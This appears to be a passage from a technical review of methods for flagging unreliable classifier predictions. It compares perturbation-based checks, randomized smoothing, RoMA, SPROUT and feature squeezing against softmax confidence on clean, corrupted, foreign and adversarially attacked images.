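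This is a practical difficulty for existing classifiers because most perform poorly on noisy images. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) describes a common remedy, which is to clean each noisy copy with a denoising model before classifying it. The certificate remains valid because the denoiser and the classifier together count as f. However, the denoiser misestimates some of the noise, so the cleaned images still differ from those the classifier was trained on, and the difference grows with the noise. The researchers improved the results by training the classifier on the cleaned images it was most likely to misclassify, which again means changing the classifier.

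### Ninety votes out of a hundred

*Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a malware detector labels 90 of 100 perturbed copies of a program "malicious", with σ = 0.3. Using the observed share of 0.90 directly would give a radius of 0.3 × 1.28, or 0.38. But a true share somewhat below 0.90 could also produce 90 votes, so the procedure uses a lower bound on the true share.

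At 95% confidence, the exact binomial bound is about 0.84, which gives a radius of 0.3 × Φ⁻¹(0.84), or about 0.29. Giri and colleagues use 99.9% confidence and report a bound of 0.78 and a radius of 0.23. They use the Wilson score interval, which is an approximation, and their formula gives about 0.77 and 0.22. The difference is small, but a formal guarantee should use the exact Clopper–Pearson bound, as Cohen and colleagues do, because an approximate bound can be wrong more often than its stated confidence level allows.

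The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all 100 copies agreed, the 95% bound on the share would be 0.97 and the radius 0.57. Certifying a radius of 1 with this noise would take about 7,000 copies, all with the same label.

More seriously, the theorem does not apply to this detector's perturbations. It requires Gaussian noise on every feature, but Giri and colleagues set 20% of the feature groups to zero and add noise to only 10% of the remaining features. Any given feature therefore reaches the classifier unchanged in about 72% of the copies. If the classifier relied on whether one feature exceeded a threshold, a tiny change across that threshold could flip about 72% of the votes, however strong the original majority was. The detector was 99.3% accurate in tests where noise affected 40% of the feature groups, but those tests don't prove a radius of 0.23 or 0.29.

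### Estimating rare flips with RoMA

When flips are very rare, counting them takes too many copies. Estimating a flip rate of 1 in 10,000 to within about 10% takes roughly a million copies. *RoMA* (Robustness Measurement and Assessment; Levy and Katz, 2021) instead estimates the rate from the classifier's confidence scores on the copies, so it can produce an estimate even if no copy flips.

1. Make random copies in which no input value changes by more than ε, and run the classifier on each.
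2. For each copy, record the highest confidence given to any class other than the original label.
3. Test whether these confidences follow a normal distribution. If they don't, apply a Box–Cox transformation, which raises the values to a suitable power and rescales them, and test again. If the second test fails, return no result.
4. Use the mean and standard deviation of the fitted distribution to calculate the chance that the recorded confidence exceeds a threshold δ.

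Levy and Katz made 10,000 perturbed copies of one CIFAR-10 image. The classifier's highest confidence in a wrong class for each copy had a mean of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059. The threshold δ = 0.6 is 0.101/0.059, or 1.71, standard deviations above the mean, which gives a robustness score of 95.7% under a normal distribution. The paper reports 1.741 standard deviations and a score of 95.91%.

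This score can exceed the share of copies that keep their label, because it counts a label change only if the new label's confidence is at least δ, here 0.6. Levy and Katz assume that a safety-critical system would warn its operator about less confident predictions. Under the fitted distribution, another class has a confidence above 0.5 in 49% of the copies. Such a class always has the highest confidence, so at least 49% of the copies have a new label, but most of these changes don't count because their confidence is below 0.6. With δ = 0.5, the same image would score only 51%. A reader therefore needs to know δ before comparing a RoMA score with label stability.

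The estimate also depends on the shape of the distribution far from the mean, where there are few copies or none. Only 1,282 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images produced normally distributed confidences before the transformation. As with the robustness radii, passing a normality test does not prove normality, although Levy and Katz treat it as a guarantee that the estimate is sound. A different shape far from the mean would considerably change the estimate for a very rare event.

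In 2025, Levy and colleagues compared RoMA with a method that calculates the exact share of inputs that violate a required property. On six small networks, the two results differed by at most one percentage point. However, between 11% and 95% of the inputs violated the property, and simple counting works well at such rates, so the comparison doesn't test RoMA on rare flips, which are the reason for using it. On five larger networks from an aircraft collision-avoidance system, the exact method did not finish within 24 hours.

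Levy and colleagues also applied RoMA to the language model that classifies film reviews. With two classes and a threshold of 0.5, the score corresponds to the share of copies that keep their label. When they replaced words, the confidences were normally distributed for 82% of the sentences with one version of the model and 75% with the other. When they introduced typing errors, the confidences failed the normality test even after transformation. Under its own rules, RoMA should then return no result, but the researchers calculated a score anyway from 500 sentences. They got 94.44%, close to the 94.61% they found by trying every possible single-letter error. Direct counting was the better method for typing errors, where the copies are easy to list in full.

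Probabilistic estimates of this kind are better suited to assessment before deployment than to live checks. The test with replaced words took up to 36 minutes for 1,821 sentences, or a little over a second per sentence, and the test with typing errors took more than ten hours. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) uses RoMA for assessment before deployment, as part of a framework for certifying AI systems for regulators.

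### Combining the stability test and the robustness test

A prediction can pass or fail each test, which gives four outcomes. There seem to be no published measurements for this pair of tests, so the table uses invented numbers for 1,000 correct and 100 wrong predictions.

| Stability test | Robustness test | Likely situation | Correct predictions | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass | pass | The label holds across the tested changes | 890 | 35 |
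| pass | fail | The label is secure now but depends on evidence that worse conditions would remove | 70 | 25 |
| fail | pass | The label is sensitive to one kind of small change but withstands the strong ones | 10 | 5 |
| fail | fail | The input lies close to a decision boundary | 30 | 35 |

A prediction can pass the robustness test but fail the stability test when the two tests use different operators. For example, slight sensor noise might change the label of a weld photograph that keeps its label at every level of darkening. If both tests used the same operator, this result would suggest that the label changes and then changes back as the perturbation gets stronger, or that the robustness test starts at too high a strength.

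A monitor that needs a single verdict can combine the tests in several ways.

| Rule | Correct predictions flagged | Wrong predictions flagged | Share of flags that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag if either test fails | 110 of 1,000 | 65 of 100 | 37% |
| Flag only if both fail | 30 of 1,000 | 35 of 100 | 54% |
| Stability test alone | 40 of 1,000 | 40 of 100 | 50% |
| Robustness test alone | 100 of 1,000 | 60 of 100 | 38% |

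Flagging a prediction that fails either test catches the most errors but also raises the most false alarms. The combined false alarm rate is at least the higher of the two tests' rates and at most their sum, so a designer who wants no more than 5% false alarms can allow each test 2.5%, however the tests are correlated. Flagging only predictions that fail both tests never raises more false alarms than the test with the lower rate does alone, but it misses every error that only one test detects.

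In the example table, both tests fail on 3% of correct predictions. Multiplying their false alarm rates, 4% and 10%, gives only 0.4%, which is too low because the tests are not independent: a small logit margin makes both failures more likely. Measuring how strongly the tests overlap for a particular classifier requires labelled data.

A weighted rule adds nothing if each test only returns pass or fail, because any threshold on the weighted sum reproduces one of the four rules in the table, or flags everything or nothing. Weights help when the tests return degrees of failure. For example, the monitor could add the share of stability copies that flip to a measure of how early the label first flips on the strength ladder. A prediction with one flip in thirty and a first flip just below the limit would pass, while one with moderate failures on both tests would not. The designer would choose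 the weights and the threshold on labelled data, and would have to check them on other data in case they fit chance patterns.

The right rule depends on how disruptive a flag is. If a flag only makes the camera take another photograph, flagging on either failure is reasonable. If it stops a production line, requiring both failures may be better. The system can also respond differently to each failure, for instance by repeating the measurement after a stability failure and reducing speed after a robustness failure.

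### What a verdict costs

The table compares how often each method runs the classifier, including the run on the original where a method needs one.

| Method | Runs per input |
|---|---|
| Confidence threshold or no-flip certificate | 1 |
| Six fixed operators | 7 |
| Sequential test with flip rates 0.02 and 0.20 | about 20 on average for acceptable inputs, 13 for unacceptable ones |
| Fixed threshold with equivalent error limits | 31 |
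| Voting malware detector | 50 |
| RoMA on film reviews | up to 1,001 |
| Randomized smoothing on ImageNet, in the November 2026 comparison | 2,000 |

Kalita and Singh measured the smallest slowdown from seven runs on VGG-16, a large network, at 7.9 times, and the largest on MobileNetV2, a small network designed for phones, at 15.2 times. Making the copies also takes time, which probably matters more when the classifier itself is fast. If a classifier took 10 milliseconds per image, the same slowdowns would raise that to between 79 and 152 milliseconds, while a camera that delivers 30 images a second leaves only 33 milliseconds for each.

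The copies are independent, so a graphics card can process them together as a batch. This shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation. A sequential test saves work by stopping early, so it loses some of its advantage in a batch. A compromise is to run fifteen copies at once and continue only if the test has not reached a verdict. In the worked example, this would clear about three quarters of the acceptable inputs after a single batch.

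Applying both tests to one prediction takes 22 runs: one for the original input, six for the stability copies, and 15 for a ladder with five strengths for each of three operators. If failing either test is enough to flag a prediction, the monitor can run the stability test first and skip the ladder when the prediction fails. If a flag requires failing both tests, the monitor needs the ladder only when the prediction fails the stability test. In the invented example, 80 of the 1,100 predictions fail the stability test, so the average under the second rule is about 8 runs instead of 22.

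## How well the checks find ordinary errors

Flips and errors tend to occur together, as Wang, Sun and colleagues found with handwritten digits. But wrong predictions also tend to have low softmax confidence, which can be computed from a single run of the classifier. Running it on six perturbed copies as well is worthwhile only if this reveals errors that low confidence doesn't already indicate. The errors covered here are mostly what Ferreira and colleagues call in-distribution errors, meaning mistakes on inputs that resemble the training data.

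### Consistency against confidence

Kalita and Singh compared the two approaches in 201 evaluations. Each evaluation scored a network's predictions on up to 1,000 images and measured how well the scores separated correct predictions from wrong ones. For some networks, they kept the weights learned on ImageNet and trained only a new last layer. They trained the others end to end on CIFAR-10. The table gives average AUROC values.

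| Networks | Evaluations | Softmax confidence | Consistency score | Label stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, new last layer, four image sets | 48 | 0.876 | 0.819 | 0.700 |
| Transformers, new last layer, four image sets | 36 | 0.891 | 0.855 | 0.707 |
| Convolutional, fully trained on CIFAR-10 | 42 | 0.920 | 0.904 | 0.781 |
| Thirteen mixed designs, new last layer, CIFAR-10 | 39 | 0.865 | 0.778 | 0.704 |
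| Convolutional with five last layers each, three image sets | 36 | 0.851 | 0.786 | 0.678 |

Confidence did better than the consistency score on average in every group. For the convolutional networks in the first row, the gap was 0.057 (95% confidence interval 0.043 to 0.073), and confidence did better for all 16 combinations of network and image set. The consistency score beat confidence in 3 of the 42 evaluations of fully trained networks and in 6 of the 36 transformer evaluations, all 6 on STL-10, where the logit margin still did better. It never beat confidence in the last two groups, where the comparison for the networks with five last layers used their combined confidence.

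The 201 evaluations are not independent, because each network appears three times with different random seeds, and seven of the thirteen mixed designs also appear in the first two rows. The results are consistent, but they come from a few dozen networks and four image sets.

The next table breaks down the first group by image set and adds the margin and the energy score, which is calculated from the overall size of the logits.

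| Score | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | Intel-Scene | Retinal scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.883 | 0.950 | 0.892 | 0.778 |
| Logit margin | 0.883 | 0.950 | 0.891 | 0.773 |
| Consistency score | 0.802 | 0.918 | 0.861 | 0.693 |
| Energy score | 0.794 | 0.890 | 0.686 | 0.767 |
| Label stability | 0.737 | 0.766 | 0.683 | 0.616 |

Label stability does badly partly because many predictions tie. On STL-10, about 97.6% of the copies kept their label, so at most 15% of the images had a copy that changed label, even if no image had more than one. At least 85% of the predictions therefore had a perfect score, and label stability could not rank them. The consistency score breaks most of these ties using the change in confidence, which raises the AUROC on STL-10 from 0.766 to 0.918.

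Some scores from a single run are weaker competitors. The consistency score beat one of them, the energy score, by 0.034 on average, although the confidence interval for this difference includes zero. Kalita and Singh attribute the energy score's weakness to the briefly trained last layers, which leave the overall size of the logits uncalibrated.

### Confident mistakes

A second check would be most useful for confident mistakes, because a confidence threshold doesn't catch them. Kalita and Singh therefore looked separately at predictions with a confidence of at least 0.90. About 15 of the roughly 600 such predictions in each evaluation were wrong. Label stability was no better than guessing at distinguishing the wrong predictions from the correct ones, with an AUROC of 0.508. The consistency score had an AUROC of 0.692, and the margin had one of 0.773.

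The flip inequality implies that mild perturbations rarely flip confident predictions, right or wrong, because their margins are usually too large. The margin is better at finding errors because it distinguishes a confidence of 0.91 from one of 0.999 even when neither prediction flips.

A weak score can still be useful if it adds information that the other scores lack. To test this, the researchers fitted a logistic model that predicts the probability of a correct answer from confidence and margin. Adding label stability raised the model's AUROC by 0.001, while adding both label stability and confidence deviation lowered it by 0.001. The rank correlation between label stability and margin averaged 0.55, but it fell to 0.07 once they accounted for confidence.

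### Why the copies add so little

Two weld photographs can produce the same logits, say 3.0 for "sound", 2.2 for "porous" and 0.5 for "cracked", even though one weld is sound and the other is porous. The classifier labels both "sound", which is wrong for the porous weld, and no score calculated from these logits alone can distinguish the wrong prediction from the right one. Perturbing the photographs can help only if the logits of wrongly classified photographs tend to move differently from those of correctly classified ones.

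Kalita and Singh turn this into a proposition. The original logits z and their changes under the operators completely determine label stability S and confidence deviation D. Suppose that, among inputs with the same z, the changes have the same distribution for right and wrong predictions. Then

P(correct | z, S, D) = P(correct | z),

and no score built from z, S and D can have a higher AUROC than the best score built from z alone.

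In an invented example, 100 predictions have the same logits and 30 are wrong. If 40% of both the right and the wrong predictions flip, the 40 flips include 12 errors, or 30%, which is the same error rate as before the check. If 60% of the wrong predictions and 20% of the right ones flip, the 32 flips include 18 errors, or 56%, so the check has added information.

To find out which case applies, the researchers sorted the images in each of 84 evaluations into ten groups by margin. In each group with at least five correct and five wrong predictions, they tested whether the average size of the logit changes distinguished correct predictions from wrong ones. The AUROC averaged 0.515, close to guessing, and exceeded 0.5 in only 37 of the 84 evaluations. Label stability had an AUROC of 0.535 within the groups. Part of that small advantage may come from the margin itself, which still varies somewhat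 within them.

The test is less strict than the proposition because it holds only the margin fixed, not all the logits, and measures the size of the changes but not their direction. It also leaves out groups with few errors, which are usually those with large margins. The separate result for confident predictions partly covers these groups. Together, the two results are good evidence that, on these images, the operators shift correct and incorrect predictions by similar amounts, and that whether a prediction flips depends largely on its margin.

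### Stronger perturbations find fewer errors

Mild perturbations may rarely flip confident mistakes, but stronger ones made error detection worse when Kalita and Singh tested them on the 14 networks fully trained on CIFAR-10. They raised the strength of all six operators together over five levels, and the AUROC of the consistency score fell from 0.903 at the mildest level to 0.755 at the strongest. The AUROC of confidence stayed at 0.920 because confidence doesn't use the perturbed copies. When they used separate calibration images to choose the level, the mildest performed best in 40 of 42 evaluations. They did not test weaker settings, so an even milder check might do slightly better.

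Strong perturbations also flip many correct predictions, as in the linear example, which counts against using a robustness test to find ordinary errors. A photograph that fails at 48% darkening may be labeled correctly as taken, but the failure is still useful to someone who needs to know whether the label would hold in darker conditions. The sweep did not test a strength ladder, since it used one level at a time and scored average consistency instead of recording where the label first flipped. A ladder might separate errors from correct predictions better than these figures suggest, but that would need its own comparison with the classifier's confidence.

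### Averaging the copies instead of counting flips

One method that uses altered copies, test-time augmentation, did beat the confidence from a single run. It runs the classifier on several versions of an input and combines the outputs. Kalita and Singh used mirrored copies and copies shifted by two pixels, and took the average confidence as the score. On the 14 fully trained CIFAR-10 networks, this score reached an AUROC of 0.939, against 0.920 for single-run confidence. Before the experiments, they had predicted that no score of this kind would beat single-run confidence.

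Averaging the confidence over the copies keeps information that is lost when only label flips are counted. If the confidence falls from 0.95 on the original to 0.55 on a copy but the label stays the same, label stability is unchanged, while the average goes down. The researchers suggest that averaging improves the estimate of the probabilities for the original image, whereas agreement between labels gives only a second, noisier estimate of the same quantity. This is plausible, but the copies also differed from those used for the consistency score, so part of the gain may come from the choice of operators.

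Averaging gave no gain on the thirteen mixed designs, where average confidence and ordinary confidence both scored 0.865. Label agreement across the same shifted and mirrored copies scored 0.742 there, even lower than the consistency score. Operators who can make a few extra runs have some reason to try averaging, but should first measure whether it helps their classifier.

### Medical images and text

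Kalita and Singh are a single group, and they studied standard networks of modest size and small images, from 28 to 150 pixels wide. Results from other groups are therefore important, especially where they conflict with theirs.

*Generalisation effects of predictive uncertainty estimation in deep learning for digital pathology* (2022) compares ways of finding wrong tumour predictions and provides some support for perturbation. The table shows AUROC values on images from the same source as the training data, with a tumour threshold of 0.5.

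| Method | Uncertainty of the average output | Variance between outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax from a single run | 0.798 | not applicable |
| Test-time augmentation | 0.807 | 0.812 |
| Ensemble of several networks | 0.818 | 0.824 |
| Random dropout in one network | 0.626 | 0.627 |

Here the disagreement between copies did slightly better than their average, unlike in the CIFAR-10 results. But this disagreement is measured in probabilities, so it also includes changes too small to flip a label. The advantage over softmax was about 0.01, and ensembles did better than augmentation. With a tumour threshold of 0.9, the gain from averaging the copies shrank to 0.006.

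The checks did less well on chest radiographs. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on images from one US hospital and tested them there and at sites in the United States and Vietnam. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks reported were false. To pick out these errors, they compared the decision margin (the gap between the network's score and the threshold for reporting a finding) with the agreement between each radiograph and its mirror image.

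The margin was the best single error signal in five of the six combinations of network and site, with an AUROC between 0.646 and 0.685. In the sixth, agreement with the mirror image had an AUROC of 0.616 and the margin 0.607, but that combination had only 480 reported findings, too few for a difference of 0.009 to mean much.

The mirror check was at a disadvantage because the networks had trained on mirrored images, which teaches them to treat an image and its reflection alike. The margin it competed with was also computed from the average of both outputs, so it already included a little test-time augmentation. Even so, keeping only the more confident half of the findings lowered the share of false ones by 6 to 14 percentage points at every site.

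Averaging a model's outputs over altered copies of an input, known as test-time augmentation, can also do harm. The method relies on the implicit assumption that this average is close to the model's output on the original. *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better* (2026) reports that the assumption fails systematically for classifiers of tissue samples, skin lesions and blood cells, all on images 28 pixels wide. The paper studies the quality of the averaged predictions rather than error detection, but if averaging distorts the predictions, the average is also a doubtful basis for judging them.

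For language-model classifiers, this comparison is largely missing. The film-review tests by Levy and colleagues show how well the model tolerates typing errors and replaced words, but not whether flips pick out the reviews it misclassified in their original form, or whether the model's own confidence would have found them with one run. The results for images can't settle this, because replacing a word changes the input quite differently from slightly blurring an image.

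### SPROUT

A monitor can also combine several signals. *Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers* (Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, 2026) describes SPROUT ("Safety wraPper thROugh ensembles of UncertainTy measures"), an open-source monitor. It uses nine kinds of measure, including softmax confidence, the input's distance from normal training data, and agreement with other classifiers that act as checkers. A second model, trained on examples of right and wrong predictions, turns these measures into a decision to accept or reject each prediction.

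Khokhar and colleagues tested the SPROUT monitor on 35 datasets of tables and images. Its best result was on a simple classifier of computer network traffic that was wrong on 22.63% of inputs. The monitor rejected 22.64% of the classifier's predictions, including every error. For one network that classifies photographs of food, it reduced undetected errors from 16.7% to 3.3% of all predictions. On photographs of flowers and faces, it caught only a small part of the errors. The monitor made classification four to five times slower.

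These results do not show that the combination works better than a confidence threshold, because the researchers compared each monitored classifier with the same classifier unmonitored, not with a threshold that rejects the same share of predictions. Some of the best results may also come from pairing a weak classifier with stronger checkers. If so, it could be simpler to use one of the checkers as the classifier.

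Each measure's importance roughly indicates how much the monitor relies on it. These values add up to 1 within each version of SPROUT.

| Measure | Tables, trained with labels | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with a group of decision trees | 0.289 | not used |
| Agreement with one strong checker | 0.189 | 0.107 |
| Agreement with five other image networks | not used | 0.479 |
| Softmax confidence | 0.027 | 0.181 |
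| Agreement between neighbouring inputs | 0.004 | not used |

The measure most like a perturbation check is agreement between neighbouring inputs, which is found by running the classifier on the 19 training examples closest to the new input and counting how many receive the same label. Its importance was close to zero, while comparisons with other classifiers ranked highest. A classifier tends to repeat its mistakes on similar inputs, but a different classifier can make different ones.

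The importance value of 0.004 shows that neighbour agreement added little to this combination of measures. The measure might still be useful alone, because when two measures carry the same information, a decision-tree model may rely on one and hardly use the other.

### Perturbing the model's probabilities

Robustness quantification perturbs the model's learned probability distribution rather than the input. Detavernier and De Bock (2025), in *Robustness quantification*, developed it for generative classifiers, which estimate a joint probability for each combination of class and features. Given the features, such a classifier predicts the class with the highest joint probability.

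The method replaces a share ε of the learned distribution with any other distribution and finds the smallest ε that can change the prediction. Let p₁ and p₂ be the joint probabilities of the two leading classes for this input. The most damaging replacement puts all its weight on the second class with exactly these features. The second class then has probability (1 − ε)p₂ + ε, against (1 − ε)p₁ for the first. The two are equal when ε/(1 − ε) = p₁ − p₂, so

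ε = (p₁ − p₂) / (1 + p₁ − p₂).

The robustness score differs from confidence because it also depends on how common the input is. Suppose a two-class model gives a common patient profile joint probabilities of 0.06 and 0.02 with the two classes, and a rare profile 0.0006 and 0.0002. The model is 75% confident in both cases, but the robustness score is 0.038 for the common profile and only 0.0004 for the rare one, about which the model has probably learned less.

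A local version perturbs each part of the model separately, such as the probability of a symptom given a disease, and keeps the model's structure. The 2025 experiments used artificial data with four features and training sets of 25 to 100 examples. Both versions held up better than standard uncertainty measures as the training sets shrank, and they remained competitive on the largest sets.

In *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification*, Detavernier and De Bock (2026) then ran tests on 14 real tabular datasets. They rejected predictions one by one, starting with the least reliable, and averaged the accuracy of the remaining predictions over all rejection rates. They used naive Bayes models, which treat the features as independent within each class, and generative forests, which are related to decision trees.

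| Result for the local version | Naive Bayes | Generative forests |
|---|---|---|
| Beat plain confidence | 8 of 14 datasets | 12 of 14 |
| Best of all eight measures tested | 6 of 14 | 7 of 14 |

Average accuracy improved most over confidence on a dataset about students' exam results, rising from 0.777 to 0.962 with generative forests. On a heart-disease dataset with naive Bayes, it fell from 0.946 to 0.892. The global version, which uses the formula above, did much worse on several datasets. Combining it with an uncertainty measure beat using either alone on 8 of the 14 datasets with naive Bayes, but by less than 0.01 on all but one.

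These are the most favourable results for any kind of perturbation on ordinary data, but the setting left plenty of room for improvement. The datasets have at most 3,000 rows, and naive Bayes often produces poor probabilities because real features are seldom independent. The results provide little evidence about image networks, which usually estimate only the probability of each class given the image and so have no joint distribution to perturb. Detavernier and De Bock suggest image classification as a next step.

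### When most alarms are false

Suppose a classifier is wrong on 5% of its inputs, and the monitor flags 60% of the wrong predictions and 10% of the correct ones. Among 1,000 inputs, the monitor flags 30 of the 50 wrong predictions and 95 of the 950 correct ones. Only 30 of the 125 flagged predictions, or 24%, are wrong, and it misses 20 errors.

The share of justified alarms depends strongly on the error rate, even if the monitor stays the same.

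| Classifier's error rate | Errors caught per 1,000 inputs | False alarms | Justified alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6 | 99 | 6% |
| 5% | 30 | 95 | 24% |
| 20% | 120 | 80 | 60% |

Improving the classifier therefore lowers the share of alarms that are justified, unless the monitor improves too. At an error rate of 5%, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 3% for half of the alarms to be justified.

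A monitor can be useful even if most of its alarms are false. If a person reviewed 125 of the 1,000 predictions at random, they would find about six errors, compared with 30 among the flagged predictions. Whether that justifies using the monitor depends on how much work a review takes and how much harm a missed error does.

The same example shows what a difference in AUROC means in practice. Suppose the scores of right and wrong predictions follow two normal distributions of equal width, and each threshold flags 10% of correct predictions. A monitor using the consistency score, which had an average AUROC of 0.819 on the first group of convolutional networks, would catch about 25 of the 50 errors. One using softmax confidence, with an AUROC of 0.876, would catch about 32. Both would raise 95 false alarms, but softmax confidence needs one run per input instead of seven.

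## What the checks catch under changed conditions and attack

On ordinary images, whether a label flips depends mostly on the logit margin, so the perturbed copies add little information. But sensor noise or an attacker can distort the logits, raising the score of a wrong class until its margin is as large as that of a correct prediction. A perturbation that removes part of the disturbance should then move the wrong prediction more than the correct one, so the copies provide information that the margin lacks.

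Ferreira and colleagues distinguish several situations in which a model may fail, including adversarial inputs, covariate shift and novel inputs. In a covariate shift, the content is familiar but the image is degraded, for instance by a faulty sensor or fog. A novel input belongs to none of the classes the model was trained on, so none of the model's labels can be right.

### Noise, blur and weather

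Kalita and Singh used CIFAR-10-C, a public version of the CIFAR-10 test images with 19 kinds of corruption at five strengths, to test the 14 networks fully trained on CIFAR-10. They measured how well each score separated correct from wrong predictions. Across all corruptions, the consistency score had an AUROC of 0.828 and softmax confidence had 0.835, but the result depended on the type of corruption.

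| Corruption | AUROC of the consistency score compared with the margin |
|---|---|
| Noise (four kinds) | 0.05 to 0.11 higher |
| Blur | about 0.04 lower |
| Weather and digital effects | about equal or lower |

The networks were also most overconfident under noise, where mean confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.38 on average. A network with that gap might, for example, have an average confidence of 88% but be right only half the time. Across the 19 corruptions, the perturbed copies tended to add more to what confidence already provided when the networks were more overconfident (rank correlation 0.88).

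Blur was the most useful single operator on noisy images. A score computed from the blurred copy alone reached an AUROC of 0.878, compared with 0.753 for the margin, and needed only two classifier runs instead of seven. Kalita and Singh explain that blurring removes part of the noise, so a prediction that changes after blurring probably depended on the noise.

Suppose two noisy photographs of welds both get the label "porous" with the same margin. One weld has real pores several pixels wide, while the other is sound but has noise in its photograph that looks like pores. Blurring averages neighbouring pixels, so it weakens random speckles much more than real pores. The slight blur in these experiments reduces noise by about a third when the noise varies independently from pixel to pixel. That may be enough to change the second label without changing the first.

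The same reasoning may explain why the score did badly on blurred images. None of the six operators restores detail that blur has removed, so the copies can't show which predictions the missing detail made worse.

### The gain depends on having seen similar noise

A fitted model can combine consistency and confidence into a single score by weighting each. Kalita and Singh tried this with different training data. The table shows how much the AUROC changed compared with using confidence features alone.

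| Data used to fit the combined score | Tested on | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| The same noise corruption | noise | +0.13 |
| All corruptions except the one tested, including other kinds of noise | noise | +0.067 |
| Clean images only | noise | +0.009 |
| Other families of corruption only | noise | +0.002 |
| Other families of corruption only | blur | −0.046 |
| Other families of corruption only | digital effects | −0.012 |

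The small gain after fitting on clean images is expected because consistency adds almost nothing there, so the fit would give it little weight. The losses on blur and digital effects are more worrying, because they mean that a combined score fitted on one family of corruptions can do worse on another than a score that doesn't use the perturbed copies.

A designer can avoid the fitting by using only the blurred copy, but still has to know that noise is the problem. The researchers identified blur as the best operator after seeing the results on noisy images, so 0.878 may be somewhat optimistic for a new kind of noise. A system could measure the noise in each image and use the blur check only when the noise is high, but the researchers did not test this.

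The advantage was also absent in a smaller experiment on four convolutional networks with a new last layer. On six kinds of corruption that Kalita and Singh generated themselves, the consistency score had an AUROC of 0.737, against 0.815 for confidence. Adding label stability and confidence deviation to a model that already used confidence and margin left its AUROC at 0.814. These figures pool all six corruptions, so they could hide a gain on noise.

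### Images from foreign datasets

For novel inputs, the checks must separate images of the known classes from all other images. Kalita and Singh gave the CIFAR-10 networks images from SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, and from CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs of other objects and animals, which is much closer to the training data.

Two scores in the next table use the network's features, the numbers in its next-to-last layer. The Mahalanobis score measures how far an input's features lie from those of the training images. Embedding drift measures how far the features move when the operators alter the input.

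| Score | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.890 | 0.853 |
| Energy score | 0.889 | 0.853 |
| Mahalanobis score | 0.889 | 0.801 |
| Consistency score, six operators | 0.841 | 0.844 |
| Consistency score, noise operator only | 0.910 | 0.846 |
| Label stability | 0.684 | 0.725 |
| Embedding drift | 0.768 | 0.811 |

The full consistency score did worse than confidence on both datasets. Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that it would not beat the energy and Mahalanobis scores on SVHN or confidence on CIFAR-100, and both predictions were correct. A network can label a house number "truck" as consistently as it labels a real truck, so a stable label is poor evidence that the input belongs to a known class.

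The exception is the score from the noise operator alone, which beat confidence on SVHN in 39 of 42 runs. Nobody had predicted this, and the same score did slightly worse than confidence on CIFAR-100. The result would need confirmation on other foreign datasets before anyone used it to choose an operator.

### Attacked images

The checks succeeded most clearly on attacked images. Kalita and Singh used projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that alters an image in many small steps while keeping every pixel within a fixed limit of its original value. They tested limits of 2, 4 and 8 brightness levels on a scale of 0 to 255. The AUROC values below show how well each score separated attacked images from clean ones when the attack did not take the monitor into account.

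| Score | Limit 2 | Limit 4 | Limit 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.370 | 0.105 | 0.023 |
| Consistency score, six operators | 0.829 | 0.800 | 0.726 |
| Consistency score, noise operator only | 0.583 | 0.224 | 0.061 |
| Label stability | 0.761 | 0.774 | 0.709 |
| Mahalanobis score | 0.723 | 0.800 | 0.875 |
| Embedding drift | 0.914 | 0.936 | 0.888 |

The consistency score beat both confidence and the margin in all 42 runs at every limit. On a mixture of clean images and images attacked at the smallest limit, it separated correct from wrong predictions with an AUROC of 0.87, against 0.32 for confidence. The AUROC for confidence falls below 0.5 because the attack makes the networks more confident in the wrong class than they usually are in the right one.

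However, ordinary confidence is a weak baseline here. Its AUROC of 0.023 at the largest limit means it separated the two groups almost perfectly, but in the opposite direction. A monitor that flagged unusually high confidence would have reached an AUROC of 0.895 at the middle limit and 0.977 at the largest, outperforming the consistency score with a single run. But that monitor would be useless for ordinary errors, which tend to have low confidence, and would miss an attack that stops just across the decision boundary.

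An AUROC of 0.83 also leaves many attacks undetected. If the scores of clean and attacked images followed normal distributions of equal width, a threshold that falsely flagged 5% of clean images would catch about 38% of attacked ones. Embedding drift, with an AUROC of 0.91, would catch about 61%. It uses the same perturbed copies, so it needs no extra runs, but the monitor needs access to the network's internal layers. It was among the weakest scores on foreign datasets, so a system that has to detect both kinds of input would need more than one score.

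The noise operator did much worse than the full set, probably because strongly attacked images lie well inside the region of the wrong class, where small random changes hardly affect the label. Blurring and compression can instead remove part of the attacker's pattern.

### Feature squeezing

An influential detector, *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017), was already designed to remove the pattern. It simplified each image in ways that should not matter to a person and compared the network's outputs before and after. To simplify an image, it reduced the number of brightness levels, replaced each pixel with the median of a small neighbourhood, or averaged similar patches.

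The score is the sum of the absolute changes in the class probabilities between the original image and its simplified copy, which is twice the total variation distance. It runs from 0 to 2. If the detector uses several simplifications, it takes the largest score. Xu and colleagues set the threshold so that no more than 5% of clean images exceeded it, which put it at 1.14 for their best combination of simplifications on CIFAR-10. Suppose a network gives three classes probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 on the original and 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05 on the copy. The changes are 0.60, 0.65 and 0.05, so the score is 1.30 and the detector would flag the image at that threshold.

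Reducing the number of brightness levels works especially well on handwritten digits, where most pixels are nearly black or nearly white. Rounding every pixel to 0 or 1, with the cut-off at 0.5, removes a change of 0.3 to any pixel that was below 0.2 or above 0.8.

The best combinations detected an average of 98% of successful attacks on MNIST, 85% on CIFAR-10 and 86% on ImageNet. Detection rates differed widely between attacks, as the CIFAR-10 results show.

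| Attack | 16 brightness levels | Median of 2 by 2 pixels | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of fixed size | 13% | 19% | 21% |
| Several smaller steps | 15% | 55% | 55% |
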